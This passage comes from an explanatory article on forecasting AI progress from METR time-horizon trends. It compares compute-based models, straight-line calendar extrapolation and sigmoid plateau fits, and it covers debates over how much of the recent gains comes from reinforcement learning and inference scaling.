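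Whitfill and colleagues then multiplied future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They report these delays relative to a plain extrapolation of the horizon trend:

| Milestone | Shape of F | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Power law | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | Power law | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | Power law | 7 years |
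| One-week tasks, 50% success | Flattening | 7 years |

Longer horizons have longer delays because more of the growth they require happens after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves on a certain date, a milestone due one year after that date arrives one year late, and one due three years after it arrives three years late. The 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon, so it reaches each milestone later. This gap matters less when trends are extrapolated without a slowdown. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* finds that moving from 50% to 80% success shifts the dates by a few months on the recent trend and by about a year on the long-run one.

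The last row of the table comes from a robustness check in which γ could fall as compute increased. This more flexible curve explained 97% of the variation in the two model families, compared with 95% for the power law, but it lengthened the delay in reaching the one-week mark from two years to seven. Data from two families cannot reliably distinguish the curves, so the length of the delay is much less certain than the existence of one.

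Horizons have since grown faster than either line. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, so a trend that doubles every seven months and reaches one month in 2029 would reach one week in late 2027 or 2028. In METR's November 2026 update, the best models already have horizons of about a working week. This raises doubts about the assumption that the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth stays constant. It doesn't test what happens when compute growth slows, because the forecast slowdown was not due to begin until about 2028.

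### Can a constant elasticity explain the recent trend?

The calculations in this subsection are this reference's own arithmetic, based on published growth rates. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold, close to the 15-fold rate in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* The elasticity is

γ = ln(yearly growth of the horizon) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

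*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223 days). This is about 3.6-fold growth a year and implies a γ of 0.49. Whitfill and colleagues used a quite different method, comparing models of different sizes, and got a similar value of 0.454.

The same source gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as 131 days, or growth of about 6.9-fold a year. The table compares this and other recent rates with the long-run trend.

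| Horizon growth per year | Basis | Implied γ if effective compute grows 13.5× | Effective compute growth needed if γ stays at 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× | METR, 2019–2025 | 0.49 | 13.5× |
| 6.9× | METR, since 2023 | 0.74 | about 51× |
| 8× | Doubling every four months | 0.80 | about 68× |
| 10× | METR's new suite, November 2026 | 0.88 | about 108× |
| 17× | METR's earlier suite, since 2024 | 1.09 | about 316× |

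A constant elasticity with steady input growth fits the first row but none of the others. Assuming faster algorithmic progress for the whole period doesn't help. If efficiency had grown tenfold every year since 2019, every γ in the table would be smaller, but the last would still be 2.2 times the first. Either input growth must have sped up or F must have become steeper.

Some of the difference may be measurement error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the old seven-month doubling time, the ends of that interval are more than two years of progress apart. The 17-fold rate comes from a short period that includes such models, so it is the least secure of these figures. The rate since 2023 is better supported. Its interval of 107 to 161 days does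 not overlap with the interval for the long-run trend, though the two are only one day apart.

If the faster growth is real, one can rescue the model in several ways:

| What changed | To explain 8× horizon growth | To explain 17× horizon growth |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth only | from 3× to 15× a year | from 3× to 70× a year |
| Training compute growth only | from 4.5× to 23× a year | from 4.5× to 105× a year |
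| Both, with compute driving efficiency | compute 11×, efficiency 6× | compute 28×, efficiency 11× |
| Shape of F | γ rises from 0.49 to 0.80 | γ rises from 0.49 to 1.09 |

The third row is closest to the model of Whitfill and colleagues, because experiment compute speeds up with training compute and raises efficiency. The row keeps the ratio of growth rates implied by 4.5-fold and threefold growth.

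Compute is unlikely to be the whole answer. At 23-fold growth a year, training compute would increase more than 500-fold in two years, while the world's stock of AI chips would grow about elevenfold at its recent pace. Even the 11-fold annual rate in the third row would soon require an impossible share of the chips. Developers did greatly expand reinforcement learning from a small base. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suggests that this made the trend steeper until reinforcement learning began to use a large share of the available compute. In the equations, this would appear as a temporary rise in efficiency, because developers moved compute to a more productive use.

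Faster efficiency growth is a more plausible explanation, at least for the slower of the recent rates of horizon growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists efficiency growth estimates of 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year, and a newer one of 10-fold. If efficiency growth rose from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, then with γ = 0.49, horizons would grow about 6.5-fold a year, close to METR's rate since 2023. But these estimates come from different methods, so the difference between them is not evidence that efficiency growth sped up.

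METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out additional compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Much of the evidence for the 80% figure is redacted. If METR is right, efficiency grew faster mainly because of an input that the equation for A leaves out.

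### What shape does F have?

A steeper F would explain the recent trend without any change in the inputs. It would also mean the forecast delays are too long, since Whitfill and colleagues note that their results are an upper bound if returns to compute increase.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple argument for a power law, taken from work by Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a task has n steps and an AI system has a small, independent chance ε of failing at each one. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n, which equals 50% when n is about 0.69/ε. A 1% error rate therefore gives a 50% horizon of about 69 steps, and halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the horizon to about 138. Error rates usually fall as a power of compute, so the horizon should rise as a power of compute, with a constant exponent γ.

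The argument assumes that errors are independent and that each one is fatal. An AI agent that checks its work can correct some of its mistakes and fails only because of those it misses. If more effective compute produces models that make fewer mistakes and also catch a larger share of them, the horizon will grow faster than this argument predicts, and γ will rise.

There is also a reason to think F cannot remain a power law indefinitely. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes AGI as having an infinite time horizon, meaning it could complete tasks of any length. A power law gives a finite horizon for any finite amount of compute. If AGI requires only some fixed amount of effective compute, as the threshold forecasts assume, F must eventually become steeper than any power law. This argument doesn't establish when the steepening begins, and the Llama and Qwen data show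 a levelling-off instead. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency has stayed about constant.

The answer also depends on the unit of capability. Redwood Research compares AI with human professionals and guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. It bases this guess partly on exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were about one standard deviation apart. Time horizons would follow a power law if each standard deviation multiplied the horizon by the same factor, but nobody has shown that it does.

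METR ties ability to an external scale, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes, so the shape of F depends partly on how difficulty increases with task length. A small gain in ability could extend the horizon a lot if people's longer tasks are mostly a series of short ones, but would extend it less if they require new kinds of planning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extrapolating much beyond one working month, noting that METR doesn't define very long horizons sharply. The one-month milestones in the slowdown forecast are already at that limit.

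### Research labour and the other assumptions

Whitfill and colleagues limit their empirical claims to 2019–2025 and say they cannot guarantee that the relationship will hold afterwards. They also assume that training and experiment compute keep constant shares of the total. An appendix shows that the result still holds if the two grow at similar rates, or if their shares are in a particular ratio. With a λ/β of 0.95, the split would have to be almost even. But only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to final training runs, according to an estimate the researchers use elsewhere. The result therefore depends on the growth rates being similar. If a company responds to a chip shortage by cutting experiments to protect its largest training runs, total R&D compute will predict the horizon less well.

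Multiplying A by C assumes, as the estimate by Ho and colleagues does, that an algorithmic improvement is equally valuable at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that efficiency gains in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) are 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If they are right, slower compute growth would reduce algorithmic gains even if researchers made the same discoveries.

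The most disputed assumption is that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues argue that this is a plausible approximation if compute limits research more than labour does, and they acknowledge that it also keeps the mathematics simple. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips.

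In an appendix, the researchers add human labour by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α is labour's weight, which they set at 0.67 for OpenAI. They use Epoch AI's figure of 1.6-fold staff growth a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small even though labour has twice the weight of compute, because compute has grown much faster than staff and also affects horizons directly through training.

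The result is more sensitive to staff growth than the appendix suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. With those rates and compute growing 4.5-fold, the same formula gives a reduction of about 37% to 41%. If efficiency grew threefold a year regardless of compute, the reduction would be 29%. A compute slowdown could therefore have its full effect or a little over half of it, depending on the assumptions about research.

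They also determine how companies respond to a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues think growth in labour might slow along with compute, because the same investment pays for both, which would restore the full 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts instead that companies short of compute would invest more in algorithms and make up part of the loss. This works only if researchers can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily they can, using changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

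Adding human researchers to the model still leaves out AI systems that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill also co-wrote, treats AI capability as an input to algorithmic progress, along with human labour and experiment compute. In that model, better AI can partly offset slower compute growth. The paper's rough calibration suggests that this feedback is not yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without growth in compute or human labour.

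## The view that the trend follows time rather than compute

Every input added to a compute model needs its own growth rate and weight, and researchers have measured few of these well. Some forecasters prefer to leave the inputs out, fit a line to capability over time and extend it. They claim that the date predicts the capability of the leading models better than estimates of compute, algorithms and labour do, because a forecaster who uses those inputs has to predict them first. They can hold this view without believing that time itself causes progress.

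METR's original forecast treated the trend as a function of time. It extended the seven-month doubling time until the horizon reached one month (167 working hours), which gave a date of 2030. The forecast carried a condition, quoted in *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, that METR's results "generalize to real-world software tasks". In a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the forecast's main researchers calls the trend's slope and the one-month date the most important numbers, ahead of any particular model's horizon. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, described an "extremely robust systematic trend".

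Two researchers at Anthropic held a similar view in 2025. Sholto Douglas advised people to "bet on the exponential", because developers could still improve every part of a crude training process. Julian Schrittwieser thought that after so many years of steady gains "it would be extremely surprising if these improvements suddenly stopped". Both expected the trend to continue without first working out what each input would do, though neither denied that compute matters.

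### Reasons for leaving out the inputs

Long trends often outlast the methods behind them. Kurzweil charted how much computation $1,000 could buy, and the trend held across mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and chips. A forecaster who considered only the size of AI models would have missed the later gains from reinforcement learning, while someone extending METR's trend line would not have needed to foresee them.

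A shortage of one input may also slow progress less than a model based on that input alone predicts. A company that cannot get enough chips can improve its training data, hire more researchers or look for methods that need less compute. Falling behind a trend can also be a reason to invest more, as it was in the semiconductor industry, which treated Moore's law as a target. If companies respond in these ways, capability can stay close to its trend while individual inputs fluctuate, though how far this works in AI is uncertain.

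The argument about parameters is better supported. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) models in detail when AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff. The modellers start from METR's line and adjust it for slower growth in inputs, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that later doublings are easier or harder. They acknowledge that only some of their parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Their previous model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a similar milestone, and the new one gives 2032. Changes to the model moved their views more than new evidence about AI did. According to METR's note, a single parameter, for how quickly doublings become easier, can move the date anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

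Forecasters of older technologies have also had trouble separating the effect of time from that of production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, fitting each to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. A formula that combined elapsed time with cumulative production fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that the paper left it out of the final comparison. Because the data could not separate the two effects, the extra parameter mostly fitted noise.

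A trend line against time has only a level and a slope, and the slope is fairly robust to measurement error. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, the count would be off by one doubling. The same error matters much more over a short recent period with only a few doublings, so the long-run slope is more reliable than any estimate of how much the trend has sped up.

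### The semiconductor test

In the comments on the AI Futures post, readers and modellers argued over what to put on the horizontal axis of METR's chart. One reader thought effective compute was a slightly wrong choice. They agreed that the trend would break if people stopped investing in AI, or once AI massively sped up research. Otherwise, they expected a straight line against time to do better than a model that allows for slower investment in compute.

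As a test, the reader proposed imagining the same kind of forecast made for semiconductors in 1990, and guessed that it would have gone badly. In charts the reader made with Anthropic's Claude, Moore's law fitted poorly against the logarithm of the industry's revenue plus investment. Cumulative investment gave a notably better fit, and years a slightly better one still.

The modellers replied by asking why a moderate change in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a massive one would break it. They had expected diminishing returns, so they were also surprised that each doubling of cumulative investment seemed to have produced more progress as time went on. The reader guessed that some forces push the trend up and others push it down, and that they roughly cancel unless one is very large. For instance, better chips help engineers design the next generation, while some of the remaining problems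 get harder. Another commenter doubted that chips and time horizons are comparable, because chips get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, while time horizons depend on the scale of the inputs to a model.

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) gives this view some support. It covers 28 technological fields. Performance followed an exponential trend over time in all of them, but a power law based on the number of patents fitted well in fewer than half. Some fields stayed on their exponential trend even though their patenting did not grow exponentially. However, patents are a loose measure of effort, so a poor fit may be due to the measure rather than to effort having little effect on performance.

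Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production predicted costs only slightly better than time did. The test also favoured production, because it supplied the production figures for the later years, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The two did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If costs fall and production rises at steady rates, costs plotted against production form a straight line on log-log axes, so the fit cannot show whether costs depend on production or on time. AI data from 2019 to 2025 have the same problem, since compute and time horizons both grew steadily.

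*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is less favourable to the calendar view. It finds that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and concludes that growth stayed exponential because research effort rose enough to offset its falling productivity. Moore's law therefore depended on a growing input, even though it looked like a function of time. The reader's charts show little about what happens when growth in such an input slows, because they stop in 2010, when the reader considers the original form of Moore's law to have ended. The reader accepted that cumulative investment would probably fit better after that date, but thought this was only because companies cut investment in response to the end of Moore's law.

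The research equation in the compute model offers an answer to the modellers' question. When research effort grows more slowly, progress also slows, but after a delay, which is shorter if effort was growing faster. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity for semiconductors fell 6.8% a year, so effort had to grow by about 7% a year to keep Moore's law going. If that growth had halved, and if λ, the exponent on research effort, is 1, half of the eventual slowdown would have taken about 12 years to appear. For AI, with experiment compute growing 4.5-fold a year, it would take about six months. Training compute also affects AI capability directly, without this delay. A moderate change in chip research could therefore have gone unnoticed for years, while a similar change in AI should show up quickly, so semiconductors are a weak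 precedent for the claim that AI progress would stay on trend.

### What each view predicts if compute growth halves

The calendar view predicts that a moderate slowdown in compute growth would barely change the growth of capability, while the compute model predicts that growth in time horizons would slow in the same proportion. Suppose time horizons are doubling every seven months, the long-run rate, and compute growth then halves. The doubling time would stay at seven months under the strict calendar view but rise to 14 months under the compute model.

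| Time since compute growth halved | Horizon, calendar view | Horizon, compute model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 130 hours | 72 hours | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 430 hours | 130 hours | 3.3 |
| 3 years | 1,400 hours | 240 hours | 5.9 |

The one-month horizon arrives after about 14 months in the calendar view and 29 months in the compute model. If research staff keep growing as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their version of the model that includes labour, horizon growth falls by 45% instead of half, and the one-month horizon arrives after 26 months.

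METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so one measurement after a year could fit either forecast. After two years, the forecasts would be far enough apart to distinguish, if METR could still measure horizons of hundreds of hours. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the forecasts would be that far apart after about one year.

### Forecast records

At least one study has directly compared the two kinds of forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) took 38 language models and repeatedly used the older ones to predict the benchmark scores of the best newer ones, starting from either training compute or release date. Some methods predicted the scores directly. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either a summary of results on other benchmarks or an Elo rating based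 on which of two answers users preferred. The table gives the typical error on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

| Method | Error using training compute | Error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo ratings | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the benchmark summary | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date gave the best forecast overall, with an error of about eight percentage points, although compute was slightly better in direct predictions. Few models were at the frontier in each period, so these errors are noisy. The compute figures also left out reinforcement learning and the computation that models use when they answer. In a separate test on all models, not only the best ones, compute predicted scores better than release date (an error of 0.102 against 0.146). Developers release small and large models at the same time, so release date is a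 poor predictor of an ordinary model's score. It predicts well at the frontier, perhaps because the largest training runs have grown steadily over time.

METR's original trend line had the right direction, but its slope was too low. Starting from the working-week horizons of November 2026, even the old doubling time leads to one-month horizons in early 2028, about two years ahead of the original forecast. In 2025, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked forecasts of very short timelines that relied on straight lines. A note added in 2026 reads, "It looks like I was wrong!"

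A January 2026 forecast by Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how much predictions depend on the choice of slope. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts the horizon implied by the long-run trend at somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she abandoned the forecast and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure, which comes from a different set of tasks, lies between her two forecasts. It is about one doubling above the long-run trend and more than one doubling below her revised guess.

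### When does the line end?

Extrapolating a trend without a mechanism cannot show when the trend will end. In an extreme example from AI Futures Project, revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, so a straight extrapolation reaches $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The modellers point out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Moore's law also slowed. *Measuring Moore's Law* finds that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year while the old pattern held, and that chip prices later showed a slowdown. Nothing in the earlier trend indicated that slowdown. Forecasters who expect AI progress to level off can fit an S-curve instead, but they then have to estimate where the ceiling is.

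Defenders of the calendar view can reply that knowing the mechanism has not helped forecasters much with dates. Engineers' warnings about chips in the 1970s came decades too early, and Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress even though she modelled it separately. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that horizon growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 update showed no slowdown yet, although the forecast could still come true by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project, however, thinks the older compute forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil have held up well compared with what their contemporaries probably expected.

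This record is good reason to distrust precise dates from either method, but it doesn't show that inputs are irrelevant. A forecaster with a mechanism at least knows which changes should prompt a new forecast. Joel Becker of METR combines the two approaches. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2025), he treated straight lines as useful defaults because they had persisted across large changes in scale. He accepted, though, that slower growth in inputs could flatten them and that a major new method could make them steeper. He also co-wrote the compute-slowdown forecast, which departs from the calendar line only when compute growth departs from its own past trend.

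## The view that recent gains will level off

A steady trend line doesn't reveal whether a slowdown is near. Some researchers think METR's data already show a slowdown. Others expect one soon, either because the methods behind the gains since 2024 are becoming expensive to scale or because they doubt that language models can ever match people.

### A logistic curve through METR's data

A logistic curve, or sigmoid, begins almost exponentially, then slows and approaches a ceiling. For a time horizon h at date t, the equation is

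h = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start and t₀ is the inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer hours each year. At the inflection point the horizon has reached half its ceiling, and its percentage growth rate has fallen to half of r.

METR's original study tried fitting S-shaped curves and found inflection points far in the future. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits one to newer METR data and finds that the inflection point has already passed. This is a strong claim, because it implies that the time horizon is already past half its ceiling and can never double again.

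The two results differ partly because the fits minimise different errors. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for a model with a four-minute horizon and one with a four-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizon itself, so a miss of a few minutes hardly matters and the few models with the longest horizons determine most of the curve. METR's measurements are least precise for those models. The researchers acknowledge that comparing the two fits directly is unfair because they use different error measures.

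Their second model splits capability into base capability and the reasoning capability that developers added from late 2024. Each part improves at its own rate and eventually levels off, and the model multiplies the two. An accompanying proof covers a simplified case with k technologies, each following a logistic curve that starts some time after the previous one. While all of them are early in their curves, their product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single technology. Each time one levels off, the growth rate falls by that single-technology rate, until growth stops. With only base and reasoning capability, growth would run at twice the single-technology rate, then at that rate, then stop.

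A third technology would restart growth, so the model predicts a plateau only if no further breakthrough arrives. The researchers acknowledge this assumption and leave the odds of another breakthrough to people who know the field. They also note that they tested their models only on the data used to fit them, and that their models have more parameters than METR's straight line. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast.

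### What happened next

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that the next model released after the analysis departed from the predicted curve. One model would be weak evidence, because METR's confidence intervals are wide for long horizons. But METR has since measured horizons of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and about a working week for the best models of November 2026, up from a few hours for the best models at the end of 2025. The horizon has therefore doubled more than once since the curve was fitted, which could not happen on a curve already past its inflection point.

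The two-component model is harder to judge. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. METR's November update shows no plateau, but it came only four months after the forecasts diverged and used a different set of tasks.

The blog post accepts that every exponential trend ends eventually, but argues that this doesn't help predict when. For years, official forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, and United Nations demographers expected the same of falling birth rates. Both trends continued. Airspeed records did level off, at about 3,500 km/h, after several generations of engines had each reached their limits and nobody wanted to pay for the next one. An engineer could have predicted this from the physics of the engines and the lack of buyers, but not from the shape of the curve.

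The post recommends Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about the mechanism behind a trend. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest version, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of s/(T + s) of ending within another s years. The post dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so T is seven and the chance that the era ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

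The answer Lindy's law gives depends heavily on the starting date. The post's version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and the ECI has followed its current trend only since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. By mid-2026 that trend was less than two years old, which puts the chance of another change within two years at over 50%, though the change could be a speedup or a slowdown. Lindy's law is a reasonable argument against being certain of a plateau, but it gives little reason to be confident that the present pace will continue.

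### How much of the gain came from longer answers?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that progress will slow because of costs. Since late 2024, developers have used much more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and for inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers. A developer pays for training once, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If most of the recent improvement came from longer answers, users have to keep paying for it.

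Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), separated the direct benefit of RL from the benefit of longer answers for one pair of models. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the version of Sonnet 3.5 that he assumes it was built on. On each benchmark, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it produced, which gave a nearly straight line. The older model sat slightly below the line. He counted that gap as the direct benefit of RL, since it is measured at the same answer length, and the rise along the line as the benefit of longer answers.

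| Benchmark | Direct gain from RL | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH benchmark, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord cautions that the 92% figure is exaggerated because scores cannot follow a straight line near 0% or 100%, but longer answers still account for most of the improvement when he allows for a curve. RL is also partly responsible for the larger gain, because it taught the model to use long answers in the first place.

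### Ord's arithmetic on reinforcement learning

Ord then asked in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* how much more RL could contribute. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so going from 20% to 80% takes four factors of ten instead of two, or 10,000 times the RL compute.

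A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, from early o1 to its successor o3. By this estimate, ten times as much RL is worth about three times as many tokens per answer.

Ord then converted these figures into generations of GPT models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier studies suggest that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. At the o1 exchange rate, the same step would take a million times as much RL compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute to compensate. That would lower Ord's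 estimate from a million to about 400,000, which would still be impractical.

RL has nevertheless been inexpensive to scale so far, because it started from almost nothing. If o1's RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much RL for o3 would raise total training cost by only about a tenth. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost.

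This cannot happen again, because once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total compute by 5.5, from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10. Each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining by July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that RL could grow by another factor of 10 or 100 before further scaling greatly increased total compute. Raising Grok 4's training compute a millionfold would take a million new data centres, each with the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity.

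### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from RL come largely through longer answers, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's original o1 charts had no numbers on their compute axes, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common alternative. If frontier developers have doubled the slope since o1, the 10,000-fold increase in compute shrinks to 100-fold. Developers had little reason to make RL more efficient while it was cheap, so there may have been room for large improvements.

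Ord's exchange rate between RL training and inference also cannot hold for every task. A reader asked him whether Grok 4 without its RL training would perform as well if it got 100 times as much inference. That seems unlikely. Epoch AI notes that RL lets models complete tasks, including many of METR's, that they previously could not complete with any amount of inference. Ord's figure describes the middle of a curve on competition mathematics, where RL and inference can both raise the score.

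Epoch AI also thinks the burden on users is temporary. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, models reason more concisely and hardware improves. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate what small models can do, and that models below some size may never become capable agents.

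### Is the cost per hour of work rising?

Progress would eventually stop being useful if AI became more expensive relative to a person doing the same task. Longer answers are not a problem in themselves if they come with longer tasks, since an engineer also charges about eight times as much for a day's work as for an hour's.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), estimated the hourly cost of AI agents from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. He divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. Every agent had a "sweet spot", a task length at which its hourly cost was lowest, and became much more expensive towards its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, about the same as the human engineers in the chart. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half,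 where it failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which would make METR's trend rise faster than what companies can profitably use. But the correlation at the sweet spots was weak, the chart covered few models, and Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were too high. The chart also included only models that were among the best at their release. If prices fell at the rate Epoch AI found, work that cost $350 an hour with o3 would cost less than $120 within six to eight months. Both findings can be right if new capabilities cost more at launch each year but quickly become cheaper. Practical use would then follow METR's trend with a delay. Ord's argument requires that delay to keep growing, because a constant delay would not flatten the trend.

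### The predicted slowdown and the results of 2026

A forecast posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 used the small-base argument to predict when growth in time horizons would slow. It attributed the faster doublings since 2024, about one every three and a half months, mainly to RL. It predicted that growth would slow during 2026, once RL took up a sizable share of compute, and return fully to the seven-month pace in 2027. Models would keep their earlier gains. Two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the slower one, a difference equal to about two years of progress at the slower pace.

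Ord gave similar dates in *The scaling sequence discussion thread* (2026). He expected perhaps a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He estimated that RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and that developers could then afford roughly another tenfold increase.

What these forecasts predicted for 2026 has not happened so far, and nothing published yet suggests a slowdown. In METR's November update, horizons still double about every 3.6 months, and the ECI has not returned to its earlier pace. However, a doubling time estimated from many models responds slowly to a change in the newest ones, so a slowdown that began in the autumn might not show yet.

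This is stronger evidence against the LessWrong forecast than against Ord, who put most of the slowdown in 2027 and expected the remaining cheap RL to help in 2026. He also warned that METR's horizons might keep rising because METR lets agents spend freely, so a continued rise in the headline horizon cannot settle whether he is right. A better test would be the horizon that models reach when their cost is limited to a fixed fraction of an engineer's wage. If that horizon keeps doubling every few months through 2027, after RL has become a major training cost, his argument fails.

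### Do language models have a ceiling of their own?

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks more compute of any kind will not get language models to human-level intelligence. In his view, a system that learns mainly by predicting text lacks a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He wants researchers to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in the world, and use those predictions to plan.

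LeCun has also argued mathematically that small errors accumulate as a model writes one token after another. If each step has a chance ε of a fatal error, the model completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, the same formula used to argue for power-law growth in time horizons. At a given ε, a model can't be perfectly reliable on endless tasks, but its 50% horizon still roughly doubles whenever ε halves.

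The disagreement is therefore about whether ε has a floor. If compute and better methods could never reduce the error rate below 0.1% per step, the 50% horizon would stop growing at about 690 steps. The horizon could keep growing if there were no floor, or if agents found and repaired more of their own mistakes. The horizon's doublings in 2026 show that language models have not reached a floor on METR's checkable software tasks.

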